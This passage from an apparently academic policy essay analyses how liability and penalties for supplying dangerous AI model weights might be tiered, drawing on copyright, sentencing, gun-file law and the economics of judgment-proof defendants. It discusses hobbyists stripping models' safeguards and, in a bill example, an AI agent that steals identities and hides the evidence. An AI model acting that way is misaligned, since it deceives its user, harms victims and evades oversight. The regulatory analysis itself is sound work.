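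A price threshold gives absurd results for the hobbyist. Nobody pays for his model, so the retail value of 500,000 copies is zero. If the law instead valued each copy at what the laboratory spent on training, the friend would pass any threshold with one transfer. Price suits copyright because the owner's main loss is the sale he might have made, but the amount that victims lose to a fraud committed with a model does not depend on the model's price.

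In 2005 Congress made it a separate felony to wilfully infringe copyright by putting a work being prepared for commercial distribution on a computer network open to the public. The offence applies if the person knew or should have known that the work was intended for commercial distribution. It has no minimum value, so a single film is enough. Congress treated the early leak as worse than ordinary copying, so this offence is the closest existing model for a heavier tier based on first publication.

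A similar rule for AI would cover someone who stole a closed model's weights and posted them. A legislature could extend it to the hobbyist if he was the first to publish an uncensored version of a dangerous model. The rule would not cover the friend, who gave the file to one person and did not put it on a public network.

Copyright protects owners who have not agreed to the copying. An offence modelled on copyright infringement would therefore not cover a laboratory that publishes its own weights, even though the first publisher's decision matters most. The harm from leaking a film early also shrinks once the film is on sale, whereas a dangerous model can remain dangerous for years after its release.

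### Two people who shared music

In civil copyright cases against individual file-sharers, American courts have counted songs instead of copies. The best-known defendant, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, used KaZaA, a program that let people download files from one another's computers. The record companies' investigators found more than 1,700 music files in her shared folder but no direct evidence that other users had downloaded them, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset* (2012).

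The companies sued over 24 of the songs. The Copyright Act allowed between 750 and 150,000 dollars for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed, without proof of the actual loss. The first jury awarded 222,000 dollars, but the judge ordered a new trial. The second jury heard much the same evidence of infringement and awarded 1.92 million dollars. The judge cut this to 54,000 dollars, and the companies chose a third trial, in which the jury awarded 1.5 million dollars. The judge again cut the award to 54,000 dollars. The appeal court ordered the defendant to pay 222,000 dollars, or 9,250 dollars per song.

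In *Sony BMG Music Entm't v. Tenenbaum* (2013), the First Circuit upheld an award of 675,000 dollars against Joel Tenenbaum for 30 songs, although he estimated the companies' loss from his conduct at no more than 450 dollars. He had shared as many as 5,000 songs over several years and ignored warnings from his father, his college and the record companies. The court held that the award did not have to match the loss, because Congress may set such damages according to the wrong done to the public.

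A similar rule for models would solve one problem, because strangers' downloads would not decide what the hobbyist owed. He would owe between $750 and $150,000 for publishing one model, whether one person downloaded it or 500,000 did. The friend would face the same range, and the jury would decide where each belonged within it. The trial judge in Tenenbaum's case suggested factors such as the defendant's purpose, any profit, how long he went on, whether he continued after a warning, and the need to deter others. Downloads could still influence a jury that considered the owner's lost revenue.

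Counting works also distorts damages. An account that had automatically converted 26,000 models would owe at least 19.5 million dollars, even if hardly anyone had used most of the files. The range of damages per work is so wide that similar evidence can produce very different awards. In Thomas-Rasset's case, the highest of three jury awards was almost nine times the lowest, for the same 24 songs.

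Critics thought even the lowest of the three awards was far too high. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had supported the reduction to 54,000 dollars. It put the final award at well over 4,000 times the actual damages, since the songs sold for perhaps 2 dollars each. That comparison leaves out any copies that other people took from Thomas-Rasset's folder, which would increase the companies' loss. But nobody could say how many there were, as is usually the case with copied files.

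The appeal court dealt with the missing evidence by ordering Thomas-Rasset not to make the companies' songs available online, even if nobody downloaded them. It reasoned that actual transfers are hard to detect, and that someone who has made a file available has already done everything needed to distribute it. A similar rule would suit dangerous models because it would apply to making the model available, which is the one act the hobbyist controls.

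Damages per copy are harder to set in advance for AI models than for songs. Each illegal copy of a song costs the record company at most about the same amount, so a legislature can choose a rough figure per song. A copy of a model may do no harm, or it may help someone kill a hundred people.

### Counting abuse images

American sentencing for child sexual abuse images most clearly shows the problem with counting files. The federal guidelines for possessing and sharing such images recommend a longer sentence for people with 600 or more. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) found that this increase applied in 77.2 per cent of cases in the 2019 fiscal year. The median case involved 4,265 images, about seven times the threshold, and some offenders had millions. More than 95 per cent of offenders also got an increase for using a computer.

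Congress and the Commission meant these increases for the worst offenders, but as storage and copying became cheaper, they came to apply to most offenders. The guidelines' average recommended minimum sentence rose from 98 months in 2005 to 136 months in 2019.

Judges responded by departing from the guidelines. As early as 2012, the U.S. Sentencing Commission took the growing number of shorter sentences as a sign that courts thought the scheme too severe. By 2019 only 30 per cent of offenders received a sentence within the recommended range, and 59 per cent received a lower one. As a result, similar offenders received very different sentences. Among 119 people convicted of possession with the same guideline calculation, sentences ranged from probation to 19 years in prison.

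The Commission argued that the guidelines should take more account of whether offenders, besides collecting images, had taken part in an online community devoted to them or had sexually abused or exploited someone. Judges already seemed to do this. The average sentence was 71 months for offenders who had done neither, 79 months for those in a community and 134 months for those who had engaged in abusive conduct. These factors are much closer to role and purpose than to quantity.

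A threshold based on downloads could go wrong in the same way. If a legislature set the threshold for a large supplier at 100,000 downloads and downloads kept growing, the heavier tier would gradually fill with hobbyists. Judges would then have the same reason to look for ways around the threshold.

The image count would also do little to distinguish the friend from the hobbyist, because it measures how many files someone has, not how many people receive them. Someone who sends a folder of 600 images to one person gets the same increase for quantity as someone who posts the folder to a forum.

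The comparison with drugs fails because files differ in what they contain. Every photograph of abuse records a crime against a child and harms that child again as it circulates, so a larger collection usually means more harm. A model is one file that can produce any number of images, such as 600 in 100 minutes at ten seconds each. Most general image models never produce an abuse image, so counting model files would treat them the same as models that do.

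### Files for printing guns

Files for printing guns resemble dangerous model weights more closely than songs do. Like weights, they can be copied at no cost and used to cause physical harm long after the supplier has lost control of them. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number.

New Jersey responded in 2018 by creating an offence that applies regardless of the number of copies or the price. The statute, quoted in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), forbids anyone to distribute a digital model that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. It covers distribution "by any means" to a person in New Jersey who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer.

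A similar law for weights would treat the hobbyist and the friend alike, as would the broad offence of transferring dangerous weights. But New Jersey's offence, unlike the broad offence, depends partly on who receives the file. A legislature could copy this feature and let the friend give a dangerous model to a licensed security researcher but not to an unlicensed neighbour.

Defense Distributed's response shows that a supplier can check recipients if it controls distribution. The company now screens visitors to its website and refuses to send files to anyone outside the United States or to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The hobbyist would find this harder because he would have to vet 500,000 people without staff. Screening also covers only direct recipients, so a single approved recipient can undo it by posting the file on another site.

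The company challenged the New Jersey law as a restriction on speech. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment can protect computer code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. The company lost because it had not shown that the law burdened an expressive use of its files. The Sixth Circuit had taken a broader view in 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code, the version of a program that people can read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

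Under the Third Circuit's test, weights seem to have little First Amendment protection because hardly anyone can read them. A university group that published weights to let others check its results would have a stronger argument for protection than the hobbyist, since it would be using them to communicate research. The First Amendment could therefore create a separate tier based on purpose rather than size.

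The law may still change. The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), and the company then asked the Supreme Court to take it. In September the justices told New Jersey to respond by 26 October, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights website. A single justice can prompt such an order, so it is weak evidence that the Court will hear the case.

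Even if the New Jersey law survives, its wording would not transfer well to AI. Defense Distributed also argued that "may be used" was too vague. The Third Circuit rejected this partly because the law covers only a narrow class of design files, and because a jury can decide whether a particular file can make a printer produce a gun. A capable language model may be used to plan a fraud, but also to translate a letter or explain a tax form. A law against supplying any weights that "may be used" for serious crime would cover almost every capable model, and a jury could not decide whether a model qualified by running it once. Legislators would have to specify the dangerous ability and how much help the model must give. Whether that help led to harm would still depend on who asked for it and what they did next.

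## Would lighter liability leave small suppliers with too little reason for care?

Small suppliers already have almost no financial reason to guard against a rare catastrophe, because they could pay only a tiny part of the loss. Reducing the damages they owe would change little in such cases, but it would make them less careful about ordinary losses that they could pay. The effect would be large for start-ups, which have enough money to take a lawsuit seriously.

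### What a hobbyist expects to pay

Economists expect a supplier who must pay for the harm he causes to take any precaution that costs less than the damages it is likely to save him. This incentive fails when he is judgment-proof, meaning he cannot pay the damages in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a loss of $100,000. He has no more reason for care than if the loss were $30,000, because a court cannot take more than he has.

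Suppose a hobbyist's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is $100,000. But the hobbyist owns only $50,000, so his expected payment is $5. Doubling his liability would not change that, because he could not pay more than he owns.

Shavell points out that people in this position also take up risky activities too readily. The hobbyist will publish the model if doing so is worth more than 5 dollars to him, although other people bear almost all of the expected harm.

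Suppose that a test costing 1,000 dollars would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm by 50,000 dollars, so it should be run. Under strict liability, the test would save the hobbyist 2.50 dollars. Under negligence, it would save him the full 5 dollars, because a supplier who takes reasonable care owes nothing. Both savings are far below the price of the test. The test would be worth its price to a supplier with more than 20 million dollars under strict liability, or more than 10 million under negligence.

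So negligence, usually the lighter standard, can give a poorer supplier more reason for care, as Shavell found in general. This depends on his assumption that care takes effort, not money. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concludes that strict liability produces more care if care costs money. The dispute hardly matters for the hobbyist, but it could matter for companies with assets in the millions.

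A lighter tier could also reduce the damages themselves. The table shows what three suppliers would expect to pay if the law capped damages at $10,000 for the hobbyist and the start-up but not for the laboratory.

| Supplier | Assets | 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 billion loss | The same, with the cap | 1 in 100 chance of a $20,000 loss | The same, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $50,000 | $5 | $1 | $200 | $100 |
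| Start-up | $20 million | $2,000 | $1 | $200 | $100 |
| Laboratory | $5 billion | $100,000 | No cap | $200 | No cap |

The cap reduces the hobbyist's incentive to prevent a catastrophe by 4 dollars, but it reduces his incentive to prevent an ordinary theft by 100 dollars. It removes almost all of the start-up's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. A cap for small suppliers therefore does the most harm when it covers companies that are small compared with the laboratory but can still pay for safety tests.

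Real hobbyists do not calculate like this. Someone may stop publishing useful models because of a tiny chance that a lawsuit will bankrupt him. Reassuring such people is a reasonable argument for a cap, though a cap would leave victims of ordinary losses with less compensation.

Suppliers can also escape liability because nobody finds them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish these "disappearing" defendants from the judgment-proof. If victims could identify a pseudonymous hobbyist only one time in ten, his expected payment would fall from 5 dollars to 50 cents. If a rich supplier were found one time in ten, a court could restore the incentive for care by awarding ten times the loss, but the hobbyist could not pay such an award.

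### Large companies can be judgment-proof too

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of 5 billion dollars whose model might cause 200 billion dollars of damage. Without precautions, the chance of this is 2 per cent. The company can choose one of three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Damages the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
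| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society because its cost and the remaining expected harm total only 400 million dollars. Under strict liability, a company that cared only about money would choose the basic programme, which would cost it 60 million in total, against 75 million for the advanced one and 205 million for the comprehensive one.

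Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to choose the better programmes. His figures support this if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The company would then pay 50 million and owe nothing, compared with 60 million under the basic programme. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the company would save 140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Fear of bad publicity might change that choice. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court.

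### Why small supply needs a smaller penalty

Once the possible harm exceeds the hobbyist's 50,000 dollars, he pays nothing for any further harm. A criminal law that punished all supply alike would have a similar effect. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) explains that if a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take 5,000. Economists call the extra threat that discourages a worse offence marginal deterrence.

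Suppose any transfer of dangerous weights carried a sentence of two years in prison. The friend has already given his acquaintance a copy and is thinking of posting the file on a public forum. He faces two years either way, so the sentence gives him no reason to stop at one copy.

The risk of punishment may still deter the friend, since Stigler expects the state to pursue larger crimes more persistently. If the police would discover one in 1,000 private transfers and one in 20 public uploads, the expected punishment would be less than a day in prison for a private transfer and about 36 days for a public upload. But this deterrent disappears if he can post under a name that nobody can trace.

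Stigler also shows that repeat offenders are more likely to be caught. If each upload has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of catching the supplier at least once is about 10 per cent after ten uploads and 63 per cent after a hundred. This helps against the few accounts that produce many of the uncensored models. But it also gives suppliers a reason to publish one very dangerous model instead of many slightly dangerous ones, unless the penalty rises with the danger of each release.

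The law has fewer chances to restrain a hobbyist who shares a model file than a drug dealer, because the dealer makes a new decision with every sale, while the hobbyist uploads once and strangers make the copies. Penalties can affect only the decisions the hobbyist still has to make, such as whether to share the model publicly, remove its safeguards, or leave it online after a warning. A lighter penalty for private sharing leaves room for a heavier one at each of these points. Dropping the penalty for private sharing altogether would be riskier, because the law would then do nothing to deter people from passing on a prohibited file privately.

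### When an exemption saves more than it costs

Exemptions from regulatory duties have a different justification, since compliance often costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. In *Does Size Matter?*, an analysis of American exemptions, the legal scholar Bradford gives the example of a factory that must install a device to clean its smoke. Installation costs the same however much smoke the factory produces, but the benefit depends on the amount of smoke.

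Bradford turns this into a formula. Let F be the fixed cost of complying, a the extra cost for each unit of size, and b the benefit for each unit. Regulation costs more than it achieves if F + a × size is greater than b × size. It therefore makes sense to exempt anyone whose size is less than:

F/(b − a)

The safety test from the earlier example costs 1,000 dollars however many people download the model, so F is 1,000 and a is zero. The test prevents 50,000 dollars of expected harm over the hobbyist's 500,000 downloads, or 10 cents per download. An exemption would be worthwhile below 10,000 downloads (1,000 divided by 0.10), and the hobbyist has fifty times that many. More than half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and requiring the test for one of those would waste at least 980 dollars.

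The result depends heavily on how dangerous the model is. If each download carried a hundred times as much expected harm, the exemption would be worthwhile only below 100 downloads. Bradford assumes that the benefit of regulation shrinks towards zero as a business gets smaller. That is sensible for a factory, but a single copy of a sufficiently dangerous model may do enough harm in the wrong person's hands to justify a 1,000-dollar test.

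Evidence on compliance costs mostly supports Bradford's starting point. He reports an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent 6,975 dollars per employee on federal regulation in 2000, about 60 per cent more than larger firms. He warns that firms have a motive to exaggerate such costs and regulators to understate them. The most important contrary study, by Brock and Evans in 1986, found no substantial advantage for large firms in controlling pollution. Brock and Evans suggested that small firms may have escaped the burden because the law, or lax enforcement, already exempted them.

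The benefits are less certain. Richard Pierce argues that small businesses cause more than their share of the wrongs that regulation tries to prevent. Bradford accepts that this may be true but still thinks exemptions can be worthwhile, because the fixed cost remains. He also concludes that the case for them becomes ambiguous once the costs of running them are included.

An exemption can also increase the harm that small firms do. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, notes that harmful activity may move to firms because they are exempt. A large AI company subject to testing duties could commission a hobbyist to remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model, which shows that such arrangements are practical, although nothing suggests that the company did so to avoid regulation.

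### Firms that stay below the line

A threshold gives firms near it a reason to stay small. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including requirements to create a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of French firms just below 50 employees between 1995 and 2007, and a sharp drop at exactly 50. American firms showed no such bulge.

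The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases. Garicano and colleagues compared this pattern with the bulge of firms below 50 employees and the shortage above it, and estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, or slightly more than two extra salaries for a firm of 100. They estimated the loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could adjust freely. The bulge is direct evidence of avoidance, but the GDP figures depend on the economic model and on how rigid French wages are.

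American AI laws probably will not cause losses of that size, because so few companies are near the laws' thresholds. Companies could still weaken the laws by avoiding them. For example, a company could stop training just below 10^26 operations, and its model might be almost as dangerous as one just above. Splitting into subsidiaries would not help a company stay under California's revenue threshold, because the state counts affiliates' revenue together.

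A threshold based on downloads would be easier to avoid, because opening another account is free. If the threshold were 100,000, the hobbyist could post six copies under different names and hope that each attracted fewer than 90,000 people, though he might lose some users who trust his usual account. Prosecutors produced most of the clustering at the 280-gram threshold for crack, but here the suppliers would produce it themselves.

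### Rules that apply before release

A penalty for skipping a safety test can work better than damages because it does not depend on a rare disaster. If the hobbyist faced a 1,000-dollar fine for publishing an untested model, and the regulator caught one offender in ten, his expected fine would be 100 dollars. That is twenty times his expected damages, and he could actually pay the fine.

A 1,000-dollar fine would still not persuade the hobbyist to spend 1,000 dollars on the test. The fine would have to exceed 10,000 dollars, which looks harsh for someone who is unpaid and whose model has hurt nobody. Making the test cheaper may therefore work better than raising the fine. If the test cost 50 dollars, the 1,000-dollar fine would be enough.

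Testing rules also correct a bad incentive created by liability. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their models, because a victim can use the results to prove that they knew about a danger. He concludes that AI needs regulation before release as well as liability afterwards. The problem could be worse for small suppliers if they were liable only when they knew what their model could do, because a hobbyist could then avoid liability by not investigating.

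*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish the weights of advanced models only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. This would put the main burden on the laboratory, which can afford to produce the evidence. But users who later modify the model can undo the laboratory's safeguards, even by accident. The paper cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. A rule for hobbyists would therefore need a test designed to detect weakened safeguards.

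Shavell identifies two limits to any safety rule. It is only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and a supplier who obeys it does not have to pay for the remaining harm. Someone whose model passes a 50-dollar test will therefore still publish it, even if it carries a risk and is worth very little to anybody.

### Would compulsory insurance help?

If the hobbyist had insurance, victims could collect from the insurer, but he has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example of a person with 30,000 dollars, seven-tenths of the premium for 100,000 dollars of cover would go towards losses he could not pay anyway. For the hobbyist, a premium that matched the risk of a billion-dollar loss would be 100,000 dollars, twice what he owns, and all but 5 dollars of it would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

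A law could require everyone who publishes a capable model to buy a smaller policy. For a million dollars of cover, a premium matching the 1 in 10,000 risk would be 100 dollars, before the insurer's own costs. If the insurer charged half as much for tested models, testing would save the hobbyist 50 dollars, compared with 2.50 dollars under strict liability without insurance.

This works only if the insurer can check whether he ran the test. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, shows that compulsory insurance makes people less careful when insurers cannot observe their behaviour. If the insurer could not check, the hobbyist would pay 100 dollars whatever he did, and he would no longer risk his own money on any loss of up to a million dollars. Testing a published file is much easier than watching how someone drives, so insurers might manage it,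 provided they know what to test for.

A legislature could instead require suppliers to hold a minimum amount of assets. That would exclude suppliers of low-risk models along with suppliers of dangerous ones. Shavell's example from 1986 is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only $100,000. A firm willing to pay for those expected losses should be allowed to operate, even if it doesn't have millions.

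Governments can also compensate victims without trying to influence suppliers. Some American states have funds that pay people injured by uninsured drivers. A fund for victims of AI misuse, financed by large developers, would help the pensioner whom the friend's acquaintance cheated, but it would not give the friend any reason to behave differently.

### Making the laboratory pay for the hobbyist

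Courts often make one person pay for harm done by another, such as an employer for an employee's carelessness. Shavell explains that this reduces risk if the person who pays has money and can control the one who caused the harm. The laboratory has money, but its control over the hobbyist ends when it publishes the weights. It can forbid some uses in the licence, but this may achieve little. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military use although the licence prohibited it.

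The laboratory's own decision to publish is easier to influence. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, doubts that negligence law covers this decision. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was drunk or speeding, not whether his journey was worth the risk. Weil expects them to ask AI developers equally narrow questions about standard safety practices, so he favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites a British case from 1951, in which a judge said that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without substantial risk. By the same reasoning, a court could find a laboratory negligent for publishing a very dangerous model, however well it had tested the model.

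Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to cover AI systems that do wrong on their own. In his example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence, so the user could not have known. Under the bill, the original developer would be liable if a human who did the same would be, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

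That would help victims when everyone downstream was innocent, but not when the modifier was careless and poor. If the hobbyist removed the safeguards and should have foreseen the thefts, the bill would not make the laboratory liable. The victims would have to sue him or prove the laboratory negligent under ordinary law. Joint and several liability would help them more, as long as a court found the laboratory liable. Neither rule gives the hobbyist more reason to take care, because he still has only 50,000 dollars to lose.

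### Hosts, pseudonyms and mirrors

Hosting sites have money, and unlike the laboratory, they keep some control over a model after it is published because they can delete the file. They can also test models more cheaply than uploaders can. Bradford notes that small firms save money by buying standard pension plans from specialists, who spread the design cost over many customers. Similarly, if a host spent 2 million dollars a year on automated safety tests for 100,000 new models, each test would cost 20 dollars, leaving much less reason to exempt small suppliers from testing. The host could also require the test before listing a model, so regulators would not have to find and fine hobbyists.

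Hosts have used their control sparingly so far. Hugging Face had flagged only about a sixth of the uncensored language models covered by *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, though flagging a model does not remove it and many of those models may be legal. Britain exempts hosts that promptly remove child abuse image generators once they learn of them. This gives hosts a good reason to act on complaints but little reason to search for harmful files.

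Strict liability would make hosts too cautious. A host earns little from any one model, so it would delete anything that looked risky, including models that security researchers need. A duty to test the most popular files and respond quickly to complaints would be easier to meet. Downloads are so concentrated that hosts could cover most of them by testing a small share of the models.

Enforcement through hosts also helps when the uploader is anonymous or abroad. A victim may never learn who a pseudonymous uploader is, and a foreign court may refuse to enforce a judgment for damages. A host that does business in the United States can still delete the uploader's file and close the account without knowing who he is. Losing the account will hurt him if he has built up a following.

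He can then post the model on a foreign site or share it through BitTorrent, where no host can delete every copy. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards channels that nobody monitors. His evidence includes a network that smuggled restricted AI chips worth at least 160 million dollars, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools. Neither example measures the movement of model files, but files are much easier to move than chips, so some shift to unmonitored channels seems likely.

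How much harm is prevented by removing a model from the main sites depends on which users find it elsewhere. Suppose 100,000 people want a model, and 1,000 of them are determined criminals who would do 90 per cent of the harm. If removal stops 95 per cent of the others but none of the criminals, downloads fall by 94 per cent and harm by less than 10 per cent. Removal would work much better against a model for making sexual deepfakes of a particular woman, if most of the harm came from casual users who would not look for another copy.

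## What should separate one tier from another?

No single measure sorts suppliers well. Revenue, compute and payment are fairly easy to record but poor guides to danger. A model's capability and a supplier's knowledge are better guides, but regulators and courts struggle to establish them. A workable law could use capability to decide whether a supplier has any duty, then use role, knowledge and payment to decide how heavy that duty is.

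### How the candidate measures perform

Williams and colleagues suggest that any criterion for regulating people who modify models should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. The same tests suit criteria for regulating suppliers who only pass on a copy of a model.

How much each criterion matters depends on the law's purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a state working group, advises policymakers to start with a threshold that matches their aim. A limit based on staff numbers suits a law meant to protect start-ups, while test results suit a law meant to prevent misuse of a particular ability. The aim assumed here is to prevent serious harm without burdening people who are very unlikely to cause it.

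Revenue and staff numbers are easy to check, and a high threshold covers few suppliers. But Williams and colleagues consider size a poor proxy for risk. American workplace rules excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records, which makes sense because few workers could be hurt there. But one person who publishes a model can reach as many people as a large company can.

Training compute is a partial guide to what a model can do, but the compute used to modify the model is a much worse one. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues of cheap ways to improve a trained model, such as teaching it to use a search engine. Most of these techniques raised scores on standard tests by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

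Suppose one of these techniques successfully improved a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. The modified model would match one trained with more than 1.5 × 10^26 operations on that test, although the modifier might have used only 3 × 10^23.

Small suppliers can also misunderstand compute thresholds. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face and found that only 1,394, or 0.033 per cent, referred to the EU's AI Act in a relevant way. This is not a compliance rate, because many uploaders have no duties under the Act and others may comply without mentioning it. One owner claimed that his model was outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models because its training compute fell below a threshold in the Act, but that threshold is in the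 Commission's non-binding guidelines. A rule that depends on hobbyists studying thresholds will probably reach few of them.

A payment test would miss people who give dangerous models away and would cover many harmless services. A supplier could also evade it by posting files for free and taking private commissions, though payment is easy to prove when a supplier sells subscriptions.

The number of recipients is a better guide to potential harm, but regulators learn it too late. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That works because the owner still runs the platform and can take on new duties as it grows. A hobbyist who releases a model for download can do little by the time it reaches its 500,000th download. *The California Report* suggests that hosts could report downloads to help governments monitor the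 spread of open models, which seems a more realistic use of the number.

Capability is the most direct measure of risk available before anyone is hurt. But someone has to test the model, and a person who modifies it cannot know the result until after making the change. American law limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which any competent laboratory can check. No comparable figure exists for how much help with a weapon is too much. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse, from the National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat automatically, but RAND, which looked mainly at language models, presented the danger as much more urgent.

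The kind of modification is easier to establish. Williams and colleagues consider changes to safety features a relatively good proxy for some risks, though a change alone doesn't show how much difference it made. For example, removing refusals from a weak model may add no serious danger.

Modifiers can also choose a technique that falls outside the legal definition. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might avoid the AI Act, gives the example of a business that steers a model with text prompts instead of fine-tuning it. The effect may be the same, but the business can argue that it hasn't substantially modified the model.

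A supplier's knowledge and purpose matter most for blame, but they are hard to prove, and a supplier can avoid learning about a danger by not looking for it. A law can partly deal with this by covering people who had reason to believe the risk was unacceptable. Williams and colleagues note that general tests like this match a law's aims better than fixed numbers do and need fewer updates. Such tests also leave people less certain whether the law applies to them.

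The table summarises these judgements. Williams and colleagues discuss versions of most of these measures but do not grade them, and their list omits payment and purpose. The last column is based on a hypothetical case in which the laboratory has 600 million dollars of revenue, the hobbyist removed the safeguards from the laboratory's model, and the friend and the seller supply the hobbyist's version. The friend knows that his acquaintance is planning a crime, and the seller has noticed a suspicious subscriber.

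| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to game | Avoids catching too many | Suppliers in the heavier tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or staff | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Laboratory |
| Supplier's own training compute | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Laboratory |
| Compute used for a modification | No | Partly | No | Yes | None |
| Payment | No | Yes | No | No | Seller, perhaps laboratory |
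| Number of recipients | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Laboratory, hobbyist |
| Capability of the model | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | All four |
| Removal of safeguards | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Hobbyist |
| Knowledge or purpose | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Friend, seller, perhaps hobbyist |

The choice of measure largely decides who carries the burden. A legislature that based the tiers on payment instead of revenue would shift the burden from the laboratory to the seller without changing the danger.

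### Upstream developers first, then some modifiers

Williams and colleagues would start with upstream developers, who usually have the most resources. When a law requires these developers to assess their models' risks, it should also require them to consider how others might modify the models, identify which changes could raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and add safeguards where feasible. For example, a developer might leave a safety margin so that an ordinary improvement by someone else does not make the model dangerous.

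Governments would also issue voluntary guidance and investigate whether reported harms came from modified models. If enough harms did, despite the guidance and the upstream duties, the case for regulating modifiers would strengthen.

The proposed rule for modifiers applies only if the original model is already regulated. It covers a modifier who intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards significantly, or who has other reasons to believe that his change could have created an unacceptable risk. These reasons might include a warning from the upstream developer, a large improvement at tasks used in a high-risk field, or the use of a lot of compute.

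Williams and colleagues suggest that the compute figure might start at 10 per cent of the threshold for regulating upstream developers. Ten per cent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold would be 10^24 operations, or 10,000 times what the hobbyist used. He would be covered regardless of compute because he knowingly removed safeguards.

A covered modifier would have to register with the authorities and tell them which model he changed, how he changed it and what he intends to do with it. He would also have to show that the risk had not become unacceptable, or that he had effectively reduced it, for instance by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. He could rely on the upstream developer's safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use), and would then only need to show that his change did not materially affect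 that argument.

This would work reasonably well for a company that fine-tunes a model and runs it on its own servers, but for a hobbyist it would be close to a ban on publishing. New safeguards would not help much, because the next user could remove them as easily as the hobbyist removed the old ones, and keeping the model in a restricted environment means not releasing it.

The hobbyist might still escape the duties through an exemption that Williams and colleagues suggest in a footnote, for cases where the upstream developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. This exemption matters a great deal for open weights, because a laboratory's safety case for publishing them should already hold without the safeguards. A hobbyist who removes the safeguards would then create no unacceptable risk, unless the laboratory should not have published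 the weights in the first place. The duties on modifiers would therefore matter mostly where the upstream rules had failed or did not apply, or where a modifier had made the model more capable.

Williams and colleagues have several reservations about the approach and say more research is needed before they could be confident in it. Modifiers may not be able to estimate their compute accurately, so a law might have to count the amount of training data instead. The broader test also leaves modifiers to judge whether a risk is unacceptable, and it is unclear how well they can do this. Some would lack information about the original model, and others might weaken its safeguards without noticing.

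They also worry that a wider regime would discourage small developers, or that small developers would ignore it because they expected no enforcement. In 2025 they found verifiable examples of concrete harm by modifiers "surprisingly scarce", possibly because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification. The thousands of deepfake variants on Civitai make that scarcity less reassuring, but the proposal would rarely cover these variants because the models they are based on would often not be regulated.

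The proposal also leaves out anyone who supplies a model without changing it. The friend would have no duties, and neither would a seller who hosts the hobbyist's version. Leaving out the seller is more serious, because he still controls access.

A much lighter duty might suit people who modify a model without meaning to affect its safety. A template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) advises them to re-test safety after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor, and to record what they changed. At a minimum, they would spot-check the most important safety scenarios. A host could run these checks automatically.

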